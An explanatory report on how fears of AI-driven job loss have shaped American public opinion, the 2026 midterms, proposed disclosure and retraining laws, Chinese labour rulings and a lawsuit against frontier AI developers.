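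Job cuts made by attrition are hard to fight because nobody receives a dismissal notice. Klarna shrank largely by not replacing people who left, which gave its staff no single event to protest. A union can make such losses visible if it knows how many posts there used to be. Local 34 of UNITE HERE, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, published a report in October 2026 on what it calls "passive automation". *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) summarises the union's argument that the university's adoption of AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs. The union has an interest in blaming AI for every unfilled post, and budget cuts could explain some of them. But it can raise its count of lost posts in negotiations with the university. At a company without a union, usually only managers know how many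 jobs have disappeared this way.

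## How job-loss fears have shaped AI politics and law

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, and about eight in ten want the government to protect workers from it. But very few name AI as the reason for their vote, and the law on jobs lost to AI is still mostly proposals and disclosure rules.

### What Americans want from the government

In February and March 2026, pollsters asked 1,330 American citizens whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent answered too little and 8 percent too much. People who expected AI to do great harm were the most likely to answer too little, but even 43 percent of those who expected very positive effects gave that answer.

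Three later surveys also found that majorities in both parties favored a tougher approach: Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and a poll that Labow reported for the Associated Press and NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The table gives the percentages.

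| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, February to March) | 65 | 77 | 53 |
| AI needs significant regulation (Verasight, registered voters, April) | 57 | 65 | 54 |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers, July) | 59 | 62 | 57 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 64 | 76 | 54 |

The parties differ most, by 24 and 22 points, on the two questions that invite people to judge how things are going under President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. The gaps shrink to 11 and 5 points when pollsters ask how strict the rules should be. The Rutgers figure is the least certain because its 5,154 respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample.

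Rutgers also found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans still wanted strict rules even as their confidence grew, so distrust of the technology doesn't seem to be the only reason people want regulation.

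Fear of job loss accounts for some of the demand for government action on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be an extremely or very important goal of the government's AI policy. About as many said the same of keeping AI under human control, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reported that Ipsos found growing support for government action to prevent job losses from AI. In April 2023, 43 percent of Americans agreed that the government should act and 42 percent disagreed. In January 2026, 72 percent agreed and 18 percent disagreed.

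The executives made their best-known forecasts between the two surveys, but two surveys are too few to tell when opinion shifted. The question also doesn't specify how the government should prevent job losses. Someone who mainly wants retraining could agree with it, even though the wording suggests limits on employers.

The Verasight poll suggests that expecting job losses is not enough to make people want regulation. Among both voters and non-voters in the 2024 general election, 78 percent expected AI to raise unemployment, but 59 percent of voters wanted significant regulation, compared with 50 percent of non-voters. Politically engaged people seem more likely to respond to this fear by wanting regulation. When Verasight asked who should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 43 percent chose the companies that develop it and 28 percent chose the government.

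### How much it counts with voters

A policy can have wide support but low salience, meaning that voters rank the issue low against others. Politicians can safely ignore a policy that 65 percent of people favour if hardly any of them would change their vote over it.

Polls taken around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered to voters, mostly because their questions differed. Two of the results below come from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) and Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, and the other two come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

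| Poll | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP Voter Poll, election day | Most important issue facing the country | The economy about 40%, the state of democracy about 30% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Exit polls | How much data centres mattered to their vote | A crucial or major factor for a majority |

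In the first three, voters had to pick one issue. The exit polls asked about data centres directly, so voters could call them a major factor without ranking them above grocery prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described them as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. That is probably the fairest reading of all four.

None of these results measures fear for jobs. A payroll clerk who expects software to take over the work would probably name the economy as the main issue. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported just before the election that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Reason made a similar argument about electricity, suggesting that anger at data centres had added to wider anger about the cost of living. This argument is plausible, but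 it can make almost any issue look important, since most grievances affect someone's finances.

Voters were clearer on local ballots, where the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

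Before the election, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quoted a forecast that AI would reach voters through two subjects, data centres and the protection of workers. Data centres became a far more visible fight. When jobs came up in that fight, the complaint was mostly that data centres employ few local people, not that the AI they run replaces workers elsewhere. Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, candidates complained online about a lack of jobs, along with electricity costs, land and water.

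Persily thought that executives' warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced public anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, blamed technology executives for predicting mass displacement while failing to explain how AI could help ordinary people. He had heard younger union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were starting and about going into debt to learn skills that AI might make worthless. These are informed impressions, and they fit polls showing rising fear among young adults. But Mamo also said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control, so it is hard to say how much executives' statements contributed.

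Candidates who campaigned on data centres got mixed results. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. But Democrats who made data centres the focus of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributed this to Republicans turning against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican.

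On the other side, Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and supported candidates in both parties. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, and they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. A politician could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular but that few voters would notice if it didn't happen.

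### Making employers disclose

Disclosure rules are the easiest laws to pass because they cost employers little and don't prevent layoffs. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. The department would publish the totals.

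The unfilled posts are the most useful part of the bill, because no existing count records them. Companies would still decide whether AI was the reason, and the unticked boxes on New York's layoff notices suggest that many would decide it was not. But knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a company that had credited AI when speaking to shareholders would find it awkward to report zero.

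When Hawley announced this bill, he said that experts projected unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, repeating almost word for word a forecast that Amodei, an AI executive, had made the previous May. Without Amodei's name, the forecast sounded like settled expert opinion, although many economists disagreed with it. Warner argued more cautiously that good policy needs good data.

The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Mills's account of the post-election discussion suggests that politicians were still at an early stage. Mamo mentioned rules on AI-related layoffs only as a possibility, and admitted that they would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss.

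States have gone further. Giella reported in December 2026 that some already require employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs. A California bill introduced that year proposed 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by new technology, compared with the 60 days that federal law requires before a mass layoff of any kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's aim of light national regulation, but it is unclear whether that would include rules about AI layoffs. The public does not clearly agree on who should act either. In the Annenberg survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI.

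### Paying for the losses

Retraining has support from both parties, partly because it requires nothing of employers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Labor Department to use spare funds to retrain people displaced by AI, but made no commitment on the scale of the 1962 retraining law. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that AI companies pay into a fund for retraining and other costs of the technology. His proposal is closer to what Amodei has suggested.

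Taxes on automation have made much less progress. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate labour committee published a report proposing a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Sanders often quotes Amodei and Elon Musk on job losses when arguing for the tax. The report estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, but the staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT which jobs it could do, which is a poor way to forecast employment. Congress has not adopted the tax.

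Other governments have also stopped short of a robot tax. The European Parliament rejected one in 2017. That year South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax, although it imposed no new tax.

A tax on replacing workers has the same weakness as a disclosure rule, because someone must decide which jobs were lost to AI. Amodei's idea of taxing AI companies' revenue avoids that problem, but the amount raised would not match the losses. Suppose the insurer that dismissed 400 clerks pays an AI company £2 million a year for its software. A 3 percent tax on that revenue would raise £60,000, or £150 for each clerk. Retraining them at £12,500 each would cost £5 million. The tax would have to draw on AI revenue from the whole economy to pay for losses concentrated in a few occupations.

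Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, doubted that the basic income payments under discussion would support people adequately. Mamo, a campaign adviser for the party that had won Congress a week earlier, said of policies for displaced workers, "I don't think we have a robust policy response."

### Limiting replacement

Some of the firmest limits on replacing workers with AI come from China, where judges have applied an ordinary labour law. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer may end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers argued that adopting AI was such a change.

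In December 2025, Beijing's labour authority published a case in which arbitrators ruled against a mapping company that had replaced manual data collection with an automated system, closed the department and dismissed an employee named Liu. They rejected the argument that adopting AI was an outside event, holding that the company had chosen to do so to stay competitive and could not pass the risk of that choice on to Liu. In spring 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a similar ruling. After a language model took over a quality supervisor's work, a technology company told the supervisor to accept a lower post, with monthly pay cut from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. The supervisor refused, the company ended the contract, and the court found the dismissal unlawful.

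These decisions are narrower than the ban on AI layoffs that many headlines reported. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes double the normal severance pay, so the decisions make replacement more expensive but don't prevent it. The same law lets companies make mass layoffs after a major technological change if they follow set procedures, which include first trying to change contracts and consulting staff or the union. Published cases of this kind don't bind other Chinese courts, although judges pay attention to them.

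In both cases, the employer gave AI as the reason for the dismissal, and the judges and arbitrators held that reason against it. Executives' forecasts played no part. In the United States, giving that reason would have carried no such risk, because private employers there can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't specifically prohibit, and it doesn't prohibit replacing them with software.

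American attempts to restrict AI at work have mostly dealt with its use in managing workers rather than replacing them. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers when software helps to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. A company could have obeyed it and still replaced a whole department with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, arguing that it burdened even harmless tools. Such rules are popular. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than one in ten would let AI make a final decision on hiring.

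The most effective American restraints on AI are local limits on data centres, though local governments rarely adopted them to save office jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to connect the two issues in December 2025 by calling for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give the country time to protect workers.

### Whether fear for jobs helps AI safety

People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to talk about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued for doing so. The researchers mostly work for organisations that want stronger public pressure on AI, and they think warnings about human extinction have failed to produce it. They argue that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

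An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Having to choose kept them from rating every message as important. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups.

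The scores are relative, so they show that jobs ranked above extinction but not that a message about jobs would move anyone to act. The researchers' focus groups suggest it would not. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. That would help explain why 78 percent of voters expect higher unemployment but only 1 percent say AI drove their vote.

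Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over jobs will lead to laws that also reduce the larger dangers of AI. They did not test that step, and it is the weakest part of the plan. A person who signs a petition about layoffs may be satisfied with a retraining fund, which would not make powerful AI models safer. Recruiting people who are worried about jobs to serve a different concern could also look manipulative, and the public already suspects AI companies of manipulation.

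An earlier survey found that fear of direct harm matters more than trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults in summer 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development on a seven-point scale, along with trust in government, AI companies and the technology. Their measure of perceived risk combined four statements: that AI may cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations.

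Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. Among otherwise similar people, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive, or about three-quarters of a point on the scale. Those one standard deviation higher in trust in AI companies were only 0.14 standard deviations less supportive, or about a fifth of a point. If executives' talk makes people want to slow AI down, it probably does so more by alarming them than by making them distrust the companies. Bullock and colleagues did not ask about jobs, though some respondents may have had unemployment in mind when they agreed that AI could harm them personally. Their data also show only that these attitudes are correlated, not that one causes another.

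Trust in government had the opposite effect, raising support for slowing AI by 0.16. This link appeared only among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, because someone who trusts one institution tends to trust the others. Confidence in politicians is now low. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. People who fear AI but think the government can't control it may not bother to demand rules.

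Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe reinforce each other where they lead people to ask for the same thing. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI was losing work and who could picture driverless trucks running day and night. He and someone who fears that AI will escape human control could both tell a pollster that it is developing too fast, and the 64 percent who gave that answer probably include many of each. Both groups would welcome a slowdown, but severance pay would please only the first and tests of dangerous capabilities only the second.

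Lawmakers have so far mostly kept job loss and AI safety apart. In September 2025, two weeks before vetoing the workplace bill, Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. That law does not cover employment and passed without help from job fears, while the workplace bill failed even though voters say they care more about its subject. Hawley is a partial exception. A few weeks before the bill on job reporting, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI for harms that included damage to labour markets. One senator's interest in both subjects is weak evidence of a coalition, but it suggests that politicians need not choose between the two causes.

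### Executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings are about catastrophe, not unemployment, but a plaintiff could use a forecast of job losses in the same way.

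Courts usually don't accept out-of-court statements as proof, but they make an exception when a party's own words are used against it. An interview or essay by a chief executive can therefore become evidence against the company. California's unfair competition law also suits the nonprofits' purpose because private plaintiffs who win under it can obtain orders to stop a practice, though not damages. These plaintiffs must first show that they themselves lost money or property, and California's courts sometimes let an organisation do this by proving that it diverted resources to fight the practice.

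The quotations help the nonprofits less with the main question. They can show that the leaders knew of a danger, or believed in one, and carried on, but not that the danger is real or that carrying on is unfair when the companies also publish safety plans and ask for regulation. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

Even if the suit fails, it may change what executives are willing to say. The case for candour depends on listeners giving a company some credit for warning them. Public Citizen gave none when AI companies warned of threats to services such as hospitals and water systems. JB Branch, who directs its AI policy work, accused them of resisting regulation and then wanting to "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking". Company lawyers will notice that the plaintiffs would have had less to quote if executives had said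 nothing. A legal rule that punishes warnings would leave the public worse informed about both catastrophes and jobs.

### The complaint that fear makes bad law

Many people in the industry reply that frightened voters produce harmful rules. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape rules to suit itself. He also blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the turn against data centres a "moral panic" and defended their benefits.

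The local votes on data centres lend some support to this complaint. Fear for jobs may have contributed to these votes, but a county's ban does not protect the jobs people were afraid of losing, because an insurer anywhere can still buy software to replace its clerks. The company builds its data centre elsewhere, and the county loses the construction work and tax revenue. Mamo, who is no ally of the industry, also thought a national ban would be a mistake, because some places need the investment.

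But voters also objected to data centres because of electricity bills and water use, and Persily warned against dismissing these objections as irrational. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres keep services such as Netflix and satellite navigation running, they answered that those already worked well enough. That is a fair judgement of costs and benefits for people who would live next door to a data centre.

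The complaint applies less to some laws than others, and hardly at all to the Warner-Hawley bill, which would replace guesses about AI and jobs with figures. Those figures would help the industry if executives' forecasts are as exaggerated as Jensen Huang believes. Companies that want better law than a county moratorium could support such measures. Penniman doubted that they would, summing up the message of some AI leaders as "set rules for us, but don't really".
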